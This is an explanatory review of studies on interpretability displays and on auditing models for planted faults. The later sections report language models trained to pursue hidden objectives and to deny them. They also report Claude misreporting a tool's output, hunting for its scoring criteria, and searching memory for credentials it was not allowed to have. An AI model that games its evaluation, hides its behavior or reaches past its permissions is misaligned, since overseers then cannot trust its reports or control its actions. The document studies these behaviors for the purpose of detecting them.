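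Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test each feature on several prompts related to the original. They use a language model only to write these prompts, and group the features by fixed rules. For example, one feature in a Dallas graph seemed to respond to the word "is". On the related prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so a better label was "say capital". A person who looked only at the original prompt would probably have mislabeled the feature.

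Birardi and Paulo's software put 458 features from the Dallas graph for Gemma 2 into eight groups, while a human annotator had put 21 into five. To test both sets of groups, they took the equivalent prompt for each of the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing that state's features and activating the Texas ones. This worked for 40 states with the software's Texas groups, 38 with the annotator's and none with random features. Activating the graph's most influential features, regardless of their meaning, worked for at most six states.

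The result shows that both sets of groups contain features that matter, but it doesn't measure how well the sets agree, since two very different groupings could do equally well. The human score also depended partly on the software, because the researchers had no human annotations for the other 49 states and used automatic groups instead. For each state, they tried several combinations of groups and strengths and counted a success if any combination worked. When they applied the method to other subjects, it redirected the answer in 78% of cases for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names.

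Automatic labels could help people decide which graphs to look at. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and used another language model to narrow them down to ten. They found two of those interesting. In one, the prompt was about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the prompt didn't mention water. When the model generated more text, it named a river, the North Fork of the Flathead.

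### Do graphs help people judge a model?

A search of research preprints found no controlled experiment in which people judged a language model with and without an attribution graph or circuit diagram. Apart from audits of released models that used graphs, the main evidence that graphs help people comes from the researchers who make them. Lindsey and colleagues believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this view subjective and say they didn't record their expectations in advance or run a blinded comparison.

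Researchers could ask people to predict how a model's answer will change when someone suppresses a named group of features. Some people would see the graph, some a list of the same features without the links, and some the graph with its links shuffled. The researchers would need prompts whose mechanism people can't guess. Many people could predict the Dallas results from geography alone, but few would expect a model to add 36 and 59 by working out the last digit separately from the sum's approximate size.

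## Do displays of internal states help people without technical training?

Attribution graphs are too complicated for most chatbot users, so researchers have built simpler displays of internal states for people without technical training. Some show what is happening inside the chatbot a person is using, and others teach how language models work in general. People liked both kinds, and one teaching tool improved their quiz scores. It is still unknown whether seeing the internals helps people judge a particular chatbot. The experiments that come closest compared people's judgments with the display's readings, not with the chatbot's behavior.

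### How a trait gauge works

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display for people who design their own chatbots. The user writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its personality. A round chart called a sunburst then shows how strongly the model is set to express 16 traits, in eight pairs of opposites such as empathetic and unempathetic. Stronger traits have longer wedges.

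Each pair corresponds to one direction in the model's activations. To find the direction for empathy, the researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment. The model then replied to 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. Another language model checked that each reply expressed the intended trait, and the researchers calculated

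v = average activations for empathetic replies − average activations for unempathetic replies.

The trait score measures how far the model's current state extends along this direction. If a is the list of activations at the last token of the system prompt, then

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖,

where a · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose there were only two activations and v were (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A state of (2, 1) would score (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. So would a state of (−2, 4), because the score ignores everything about a state except its position along v.

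Finally, the program divides the score by the most extreme score produced by specially written prompts. If that extreme was 4, a score of 2 appears on the chart as 0.5. The 0.5 means the score is half that of the most empathetic prompt tested, not that half the chatbot's replies will be empathetic.

To check the scores, the researchers had a language model write system prompts meant to express each trait at five levels. The intended level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the eight pairs, including empathy and toxicity. The scores matched the intended level least closely for two of the faults that users would most want to know about. It accounted for only about 56% of the variation for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

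### Eighty people design a chatbot

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to create a chatbot companion that could offer emotional support, then chat with it for ten minutes. Forty-two of them saw the sunburst for their system prompt, and the rest saw only a list of trait definitions. Before seeing either, everyone predicted how strongly their chatbot would express each trait.

These predictions differed significantly from the trait scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably anticipate what their system prompts will do.

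But nobody rated how the chatbots actually behaved, so the mismatch could come from errors in the scores. It could also come from the rating scale. People gave each pair of traits one number from 0 to 10, with 5 as the midpoint, so a rating of 8 for empathy was converted to 0.6. If the chart showed 0.4, this counted as an overestimate, even though both numbers might describe the same chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that the coarse scale may have made predictions look more extreme than they were. People's predictions did rise and fall with the scores for all 15 traits, so they had some idea of what their prompts would do.

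Seeing the sunburst made little difference to what people did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and their finished chatbots had similar trait scores. They also felt no more able to predict unintended behavior. Participants didn't make new trait predictions after seeing the chart, so the experiment can't show whether their predictions became more accurate.

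The headline result is that the sunburst increased trust. After the chat, people who had seen it rated their trust at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). There are two problems with this result. It was the only significant one of ten comparisons between the groups' questionnaire answers, and if the groups didn't really differ on anything, the chance of at least one such result would be roughly

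1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%,

treating the comparisons as independent. Also, the sunburst group had reported somewhat more trust before they saw the chart, although that difference wasn't significant. The change in trust from before to after, which is the better measure of the chart's effect, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437).

A real increase in trust would not necessarily be good news either. Without better judgment to go with it, it would be false confidence.

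People liked the sunburst, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. It may also have warned at least one of them, who had asked for an honest chatbot, noticed on the chart that honesty wasn't a priority, and then received false information from the chatbot.

### A gauge that follows the conversation

A chatbot's behavior can change during a conversation, which a chart based only on the system prompt can't show. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn tested a live version of the chart with 246 people and a larger model in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026). They reduced the trait pairs to six, and the new scores matched the intended levels much better, accounting for at least 90% of the variation for every pair.

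Everyone first chatted with a chatbot for ten minutes without a display. In a second session, one group again had no display, another saw a fixed sunburst, and a third saw a sunburst that changed after every message. The live version also had a graph of each trait's history and an alert for the trait that had just changed most. After each chat, people rated the chatbot on the six pairs, and the researchers calculated

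error = √(average of (rating − trait score)²),

with both on a scale from −1 to 1 and the trait scores averaged over the conversation. They call this calibration error, but it has nothing to do with how sure people were.

In the second session, people with either chart had lower errors than people without one (p = 0.008), and the live chart did better than the fixed one (p = 0.037). Both differences were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. The benefit was mainly for a chatbot told to play any character the user wanted, whose trait scores changed more than an ordinary assistant's.

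The live chart could have given people the answers, since they could average its readings by eye and get a low error without paying attention to anything the chatbot wrote. Karny and colleagues reply that people had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't just copy a single reading, but this doesn't rule out averaging.

One participant shows why this matters. This person looked at the live chart but preferred to judge the chatbot by its replies, found it "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative throughout, with an average of −0.38, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error. They also say that the replies seemed supportive on the surface. Suppose independent readers had rated those replies at 0.8. The answer key would then change the result completely:

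| | Rating | Error against trait score (−0.38) | Error against readers (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant who read the replies | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.20 |
| Someone who copied the chart | −0.38 | 0 | 1.18 |

The activations might have revealed a coldness that the text concealed, but the study has no separate evidence of this.

Another case suggests that the scores measure something people can notice. A participant with the fixed chart saw a slightly positive reading for empathy but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy −0.7. The participant did not know that the score had dropped sharply after a question about retirement savings and stayed low. The fixed chart seems to have misled another participant, who used it as a guide and rated the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, although most of its later scores pointed strongly toward honesty.

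In the first session, when nobody had a chart, errors were higher after the chat than before it, rising from 0.57 to 0.63 for the ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that people can't learn a model's internal state from its text. The same result could occur if the scores missed qualities that people correctly saw in the replies. Independent readers' ratings of the conversations would help distinguish between these explanations, and would also show whether the charts improved people's judgment of behavior.

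The results for confidence are also tentative. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), while the groups with charts showed no significant rise. The charts may have prevented overconfidence, but a significant rise in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differed.

### What a chatbot has inferred about its user

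While the sunburst shows the chatbot's own traits, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard, TalkTuner, that shows what a model's activations indicate about the user. It displays the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as bars that change during the conversation.

The readings come from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. For each category, such as "older adult", the probe calculates

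p = σ(x · θ),

where x is the list of activations, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 2 becomes 0.88, which the dashboard would display as 88%. The researchers trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users of known types.

People can also change the readings. If someone sets gender to male, the program adds a multiple of a learned direction to the activations and the chatbot writes a new answer. In a test with 30 questions per attribute, another language model could nearly always match each of two answers to the type of user it was written for. This is good evidence that the directions affect the answers.

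The probes were at least 94% accurate on artificial conversations outside their training data, but less accurate with real people. In a study with 19 participants, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, their accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, although with so few people this gap could be due to chance.

A dashboard reading that is wrong about the user can still help people understand the model if it accurately shows what the model assumes. One man's dashboard classified him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The reading correctly showed the mistaken assumption behind those suggestions.

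Nearly half the participants found what they considered biased answers by changing the characteristics the chatbot attributed to them. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three got more detailed answers with gender set to male than with it set to female. But two answers can differ for other reasons, including side effects of the intervention, so it takes repeated tests to establish a consistent bias.

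In interviews, people said they trusted the chatbot more when its readings about them were correct and less when they discovered stereotypes. This is more encouraging than a general increase in trust, because their trust depended on what they had learned. But Chen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict how the chatbot would respond to a different user, so the study doesn't show whether people's understanding was accurate. Most participants had a background in science or technology, and nine of the 19 had doctorates, so the results may not apply to people without technical training.

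### Learning how a transformer works

Other displays are for people who want to know how language models work in general. One of the most popular is the website *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024). It runs GPT-2 in the visitor's browser and draws the flow of information from the visitor's own text, through attention and the MLP, to the probabilities for the next token. Visitors can open each step to see the calculation. They can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

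Cho and colleagues gave 90 people who knew little about generative AI up to 45 minutes with the website, an illustrated blog post or a series of videos. Everyone then answered seven multiple-choice questions, such as why a model has several attention heads. Website users answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than blog readers or video viewers did (p = 0.021 for each comparison).

The website's advantage tended to be largest on topics it let people experiment with. Its users did worse on the purpose of the MLP, the only topic without its own interactive elements. Seven questions are limited evidence about any one topic, but this pattern suggests that experimenting helped.

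Video viewers scored lower than website users but rated their own understanding about as highly. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth explanation can make people feel they have understood something they can't recall later. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, animations of a moving ball helped students recognize the right answer but not work it out for themselves afterwards.

The comparison is weaker because the researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly for not studying properly. To be included, participants had to answer simple questions about their own material and spend more than five minutes on it. If one format made more people give up, excluding them would make that format look better than it was. The quiz came straight after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how much people remembered later.

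### Reading a prediction layer by layer

Someone who knows the parts of a transformer may still not know how it arrived at a particular answer. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to make the logit lens and activation patching, two research techniques for studying this, usable by beginners.

The logit lens takes a model's final step, the conversion of activations into token scores, and applies it after an earlier layer. If h(ℓ) is the running total after layer ℓ, and W is the set of weights the model uses to score tokens at the end, then, leaving out some rescaling,

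early scores = W h(ℓ).

Suppose the running total were just two numbers, (3, 1), and W contained the weights (1, 0) for "France", (0.8, 0.2) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome". The scores would be 3 for France, 2.6 for Paris and 1 for Rome. The logit lens would display "France", although the model might still answer "Paris".

Lincroft and colleagues gave a 70-billion-weight version of Llama the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". After layer 20, the top-ranked token at the position of "Tower" was "France", and "Paris" was third. This suggests that the model had already retrieved the tower's location. But later layers can overwrite a token that ranks highly in the middle of the model, and the model may use information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

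Before building their tool, the researchers taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students, using a conventional heat map with layers along one axis and tokens along the other. Ten had little or no familiarity with heat maps, and participants struggled to connect the heat map to the model's layers. This fits the expectation that novices would find heat maps of internal states harder to read than heat maps over photographs.

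The students could still find interesting things. One entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in the middle layers, though the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion from the result. Some of the most confident students became less sure that they could explain how language models work, which may have been an improvement if they had been overconfident. Several wanted a way to test whether the model used the information they saw.

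### Moving Paris into the Colosseum

Activation patching is such a test. PatchLens shows one grid of words for the Eiffel Tower prompt and another for "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". The user does the following:

1. Find the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 in the first grid.
2. Drag it onto the cell for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", at layer 20 in the second grid.
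3. The program runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activations at that point with those from the Eiffel Tower prompt.
4. A third grid shows the result, and the answer is now "Paris".

As in the earlier example of France and Italy, the new answer shows that the model used information in the inserted activations. But the user can't conclude that the model stores the location only there, or that layer 20 would matter for other landmarks. A researcher would repeat the test at many layers and positions, with many pairs of prompts. If the answer doesn't change, a beginner may have trouble telling whether the result is informative, the prompt was badly chosen, or the tool is broken.

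### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues compared the two tools in a trial with 61 people who had no formal background in AI. After using one of the tools, people answered 13 multiple-choice questions about language models. One question was why a chatbot might cite a court case that doesn't exist. The correct answer was that chatbots produce both true and false statements by predicting likely text.

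| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions correct, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote their own prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

PatchLens users got 1.22 fewer questions right on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. Since the interval includes zero, the trial doesn't establish that either tool was better.

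The trial doesn't show that the tools are equally good either. The interval includes a Transformer Explainer advantage of more than 2.5 questions, about a fifth of the test. With this number of people, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more. To show that the tools were about equal, the researchers would have to decide in advance what difference was too small to matter, such as one question, and then get an interval within that limit. In this trial, even an observed difference of zero would have had an interval extending about 1.56 questions in each direction.

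Other features of the trial make the result harder to interpret. Transformer Explainer users were more interested in AI from the start, although the gap stayed about the same size after adjusting for this and for their exposure to AI in the media. One question used the term "weights" in its correct answer and in two of its three wrong answers. That term appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens lessons, and without that question, the gap shrank to 0.91. The trial also can't show how much either group learned, because nobody took the test beforehand and there was no group without a tool.

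PatchLens users rated their understanding about as highly as the others did, though they scored lower on average. If the difference in scores is real, they were less aware of what they didn't know.

The difference in mental demand is clearer (p = 0.009). Lincroft and colleagues also found that PatchLens users more often reported trouble operating the tool, while Transformer Explainer users more often reported trouble with technical terms.

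The largest difference was in how many people wrote their own prompts, partly because of how the tools work. PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its lessons suggest that people try their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. Many PatchLens users adapted questions from the lessons. In one lesson, people ask the model to complete a sentence about a favorite color they never told it, which shows that the model's only information about them comes from the prompt. One person asked about pets instead. This is a sensible way to experiment, but the trial doesn't show whether people who did it understood more.

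### Does general knowledge help people judge a model?

A person could get every question in these quizzes right and still be unable to predict what a particular chatbot will do. For example, a person can't predict whether a model will flatter them or refuse a request just from knowing that it produces one token at a time. Neither trial included a task in which participants predicted a chatbot's behavior.

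General knowledge might still help indirectly, by making people more careful about what they believe. Lincroft and colleagues describe two studies with conflicting results. Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses. Puppart and Aru found that after people read a short explanation of how a model works and what its limits are, they accepted its wrong recommendations as often as before and ignored more of its correct ones.

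## Do views of a model's internals help people find hidden faults?

Someone can do well on a quiz about language models and still miss a hidden fault in a particular one. To test whether people can find faults, researchers plant one, usually by training the model on some altered examples, and record who finds it. In image classifiers, pictures of the internals helped people find some planted faults but not others. In language models, AI agents have done most of the searching, and questioning the model skillfully has often worked better than looking inside it.

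### Twelve faults in an image classifier

Researchers who plant a fault in a classifier know what triggers it, so they can check whether an engineer's explanation of the fault is right, whereas there is often no way to check an explanation of an ordinary classifier's mistake. Planted faults also resemble an important kind of real fault, one that appears only under conditions missing from the test set. For example, if a classifier fails only when a fork is in view, a test set without forks won't reveal the fault.

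Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 such faults, called trojans, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For four of them, the trigger was a small picture pasted into the photograph. A smiley face, for example, made the network label almost any photograph "bullfrog". For another four, the trigger was a texture covering the whole image, so the network labeled a piggy bank that looked as if it were made of jellybeans "ruler". The last four triggers were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the network label a photograph "cicada". Planting the trojans lowered the network's overall accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points.

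The researchers then tried nine tools that produce images meant to reveal the trigger. Some were feature visualizations. Others used an image generator to make a patch that changes the network's answer when someone pastes it into a photograph. Another tool, SNAFUE, selected natural images that the network represents similarly to such patches. None of the tools needed a photograph containing the trigger.

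A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each fault, people chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. The group that saw images from every tool did best, but its lead was not significant. Different tools worked for different faults, and it was hard to predict which would work, which is a reason to use several. None of the tools generally worked for the textures.

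The best method scored 49%, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. If a share k of people recognize the trigger and the rest pick one of the eight options at random, then

k + (1 − k) / 8 = 0.49,

which gives k ≈ 0.42. Even this may be generous to the tools, because a real auditor doesn't get a list of eight possible faults to choose from.

Some of the tools drew the network's output neuron for the wrong label, such as "cicada". Others drew the ten neurons in the layer before it that most raised that label's score. People did worse with these inner neurons. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the ten pictures showed things unrelated to the fault. An overseer who inspects a few promising neurons could easily miss a problem for the same reason.

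The drawing method also mattered, since one way of generating a picture of the output neuron was among the best tools and another was among the worst. A fault may therefore be present even when a picture doesn't show it.

Real faults may be harder to find than the ones planted in this study, because planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong answer. With 100 people in each group, the score for a single fault could also be off by about 10 points either way. Engineers might do better than the participants, who were members of the public and saw only a set of pictures. An engineer could have tested each suspicion, for example by pasting a fork into a photograph.

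### Better tools in 2024

A later contest used the same 12 faults. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team led by Jieun Yun beat the earlier best of 49% with an improved patch generator. Across the original study and the competition, people found every pasted picture and every object with the help of at least one method, but they did not find the textures.

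In a second challenge, the entrants themselves searched for four secret faults, using any method they chose. The triggers for these faults were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | What it produces | Secret faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Improved patch generator | Synthetic patches | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A list of words | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Realistic images with captions | 3 of 4 |
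| Prototype Generation | Feature visualizations | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Natural images | 1 of 4 |

TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, shows no pictures at all. It converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, then calculates how quickly a label's score rises along that direction:

sensitivity = (gradient of the label's score) · (direction for the word).

The program does this for many words, repeats the calculation on a normal network, and lists the words whose results differ most between the two networks. One secret fault made the network mistake carrots for drums. A normal network is unlikely to connect the two, so "carrot" should stand out on the list for "drum".

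The other entry that found all four faults also used a comparison with a normal network. The comparison probably helped a great deal, since Prototype Generation, which lacked one, tended to show ordinary features of the label instead of the trigger. But an auditor rarely has a copy of the model known to be free of the fault. An earlier version might work if it predates the fault.

### Heat maps as debugging tools

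A saliency map covers one input at a time, so it can reveal a trigger only if someone already has an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues ran 16 saliency methods on images with a pasted trigger and measured how well the bright region matched the trigger's position. Most of the methods did not clearly beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. This test involved no human participants.

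In a related study, *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), Denain and Steinhardt tested whether several kinds of visualization look different for a normal model and one trained abnormally. The visualizations differed when the abnormality was extreme, but often not when it was subtle. They also often failed to show which images caused the abnormal behavior. Even skilled readers can't distinguish a faulty model from a normal one if the two produce nearly the same picture.

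Better saliency maps might not change how people judge models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed people a model's predictions and saliency maps, and asked whether they would recommend the model. People mostly failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied instead on whether the predicted labels were right. The maps could show that a model was using the background of a photograph, but they were much less useful for finding training images with wrong labels.

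A 2022 follow-up by Adebayo and colleagues focused on cues that the user doesn't know about in advance. Heat maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing these cues, especially ones that were hard to see, such as a slight blur. Heat maps also sometimes made a model appear to depend on a cue when it didn't, which could lead an auditor to report a fault that doesn't exist.

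These results seem to conflict with Müller's review, which found that heat maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias or bug. The results may differ because a heat map can help someone who is looking at several images that share a visible cue, such as a watermark, but helps much less when someone has no such images or doesn't know what kind of cue to look for.

### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

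A fault in a language model can be hard to point to. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these supposed errors from documents, and it also exploited some that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

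Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using SAE features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

This is one of the few tests in which people used views of a language model's internals to look for a known fault. But the successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth team had neither. With only four teams and several techniques used at once, the result can't show how much the SAE features contributed.

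Later benchmarks replace the teams with AI agents, which can repeat a search thousands of times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

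An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools all prompted the model in unusual ways. In the most successful, a second AI system writes the openings of many documents and the model continues them as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. The other two had the model write the user's next message (53.2%) or continue a reply that someone else had begun (51.6%).

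Tools that used the models' internals helped mainly with the easier models, which had learned their behavior by reading documents about it and had weaker training against confessing. On these models, the success rate rose from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. SAE features and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model toward honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

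Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent didn't turn it into a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They attribute it to agents using the tool too little, failing to separate useful output from noise, or failing to draw the right hypothesis from what they saw. People could have the same problems, but nobody has repeated the benchmark with human investigators. A stronger agent might also get more out of the same tools.

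The results also depend on how easily a model's bias shows in its outputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes another set of models with planted biases, again investigated by an AI agent. The more often a model's outputs stated its bias, the more often the agent found it by questioning alone, with a correlation of 0.79. If most models in a benchmark often produce such outputs, almost any tool will appear to work.

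### When the model could simply be asked

An agent with a tool for inspecting a model's internals may find a fault from what the model says rather than from the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they designed a benchmark to remove it. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no, each by a hidden rule. Each model saw ten facts, such as a car's color, horsepower and year, but its rule used only one to four of them.

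One group of models was trained to give the true reason for its answers, and another to give a false reason based on facts that weren't in the rule. A third group had no training in giving reasons.

For each model, an AI system received ten example answers and sometimes the output of one tool. It wrote its guess at the rule, and a second AI system used that guess to predict 90 more answers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

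| Extra information | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient for each fact | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The middle column shows how the confounder works. A study that compared relevance patching only with the ten examples would report a gain of 6.4 points from patching. But asking these models for their reasons gains 8.8 points without access to their internals.

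Asking the models for their reasons helped little or did harm when they gave false reasons or had not been trained to give any. In these cases, the two gradient-based methods still improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points. Both methods give each fact a single number that estimates how much it influenced the answer. One of them, relevance patching, is a refined version of the gradient. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The circuit tracing used the same free software that people use to make attribution graphs.

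Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

largest gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2),

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer, beyond the examples, the stated reason and the new input. If I is zero, the tool can't improve even an ideal reader's predictions. If it is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain can be no more than 10 percentage points. This resembles the earlier calculation of how much room an explanation has to help, except that here the tool can draw on the activations.

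To find out why most of the tools failed, the researchers examined what their scores depended on. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% in the logit lens's scores. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores came from which fact was being scored. The logit lens might therefore give "color" a high score simply because the model was processing a color, whether or not color affected the answer, and a reader could easily take that score as evidence that color was part of the rule.

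The successful methods are closely related to the simplest heat map. They identify which parts of the input mattered, which is what this task required, so the result doesn't show that gradients are better for finding something like a hidden loyalty. The models were also small, the facts had clear names, and the AI system couldn't choose its own examples. Every reader was an AI system, so the benchmark didn't test whether people would do better with an attribution graph. Its results show that future experiments with people need a group that can question the model but can't see its internals.

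### Investigations without an answer key

AI companies also use these tools on models they are about to release, whose faults nobody knows in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes several cases.

In one case, a software tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. Staff saw that features related to bugs and deception were active, so they suspected that Claude was deliberately misleading the user. An attribution graph suggested a less worrying explanation, that Claude had already worked out 491 while reading the question and this earlier result overrode the tool's answer.

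But features for deception were also active after Claude had written the wrong report. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, produced phrases such as "a deceptive response" at the same point. Anthropic concludes that Claude didn't change the number in order to deceive, but afterwards represented what it had done as misleading. The displays were useful together because the features and the oracle described Claude's state, while the graph gave a possible cause of the answer. Someone who saw only the features might have reached a more alarming conclusion.

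In the most convincing case, staff could check what the tools showed against the model's training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a message entirely in English. One user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and got an answer in Russian. The activation oracle and an SAE feature both pointed to Russian before "vodka" had appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). By following the readouts, the researchers found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

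Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a much larger search. A program monitored features that represent concepts such as deception and unsafe behavior in samples of training transcripts. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation ranked in the top 1% relative to a reference set. At that threshold, 100,000 transcripts would produce about 1,000 flags per feature even if nothing were wrong. A Claude model therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deception. People then read the most worrying groups.

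| Question | Readout | Who read it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Claude misreport the tool's answer? | Features, attribution graph, activation oracle | Staff |
| Why did it reply in Russian? | Activation oracle, features | Staff, helped by a keyword search |
| Which training transcripts show misbehavior? | Features | A Claude model, then staff |
| Does Claude recognize a test without saying so? | Activation oracle | A Claude model |

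The search turned up real incidents. In one, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while Claude was looking through files for the criteria that would decide its score. The transcript shows what Claude did, so people could confirm the behavior without relying on the label. The number of incidents the search missed remains uncertain because nobody had planted a known number of them.

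Seeing that a feature is active also doesn't show whether it makes a behavior more or less likely. In another incident, Claude searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic strengthened this feature, Claude often refused to continue rather than searching more. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because Claude went back to ordinary ways of doing the task.

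### Pictures and answers in words

An activation oracle gives readers sentences, so they don't have to work out what a set of example texts has in common. Anthropic describes the original activation oracles as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. The version in the system cards writes a free-form description of one activation at a time, and Anthropic now calls it an activation verbalizer.

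Training it requires a second model that tries to work backward from the description:

activation h → description in words → rebuilt activation ĥ.

The pair improves by making the error ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

share explained = 1 − (average error / variance of the activations).

The verbalizers' descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variation in the model's activations. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter introduction to the method, the descriptions become more informative as the activations rebuilt from them become more accurate.

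This score doesn't measure whether a description is true. If a passage is about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the passage never mentions, perhaps because the name helps to rebuild a similar activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such details are often false while the general theme is right. They trust a claim more when it appears at several neighboring tokens. The verbalizer's confident style isn't evidence of accuracy, because it comes from summaries by another Claude model that the verbalizer learned to imitate before its main training.

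Researchers can test a description by editing it. When Claude began a rhyme about someone grabbing a carrot, the verbalizer's description suggested that Claude was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something that affected the output, though not the whole plan.

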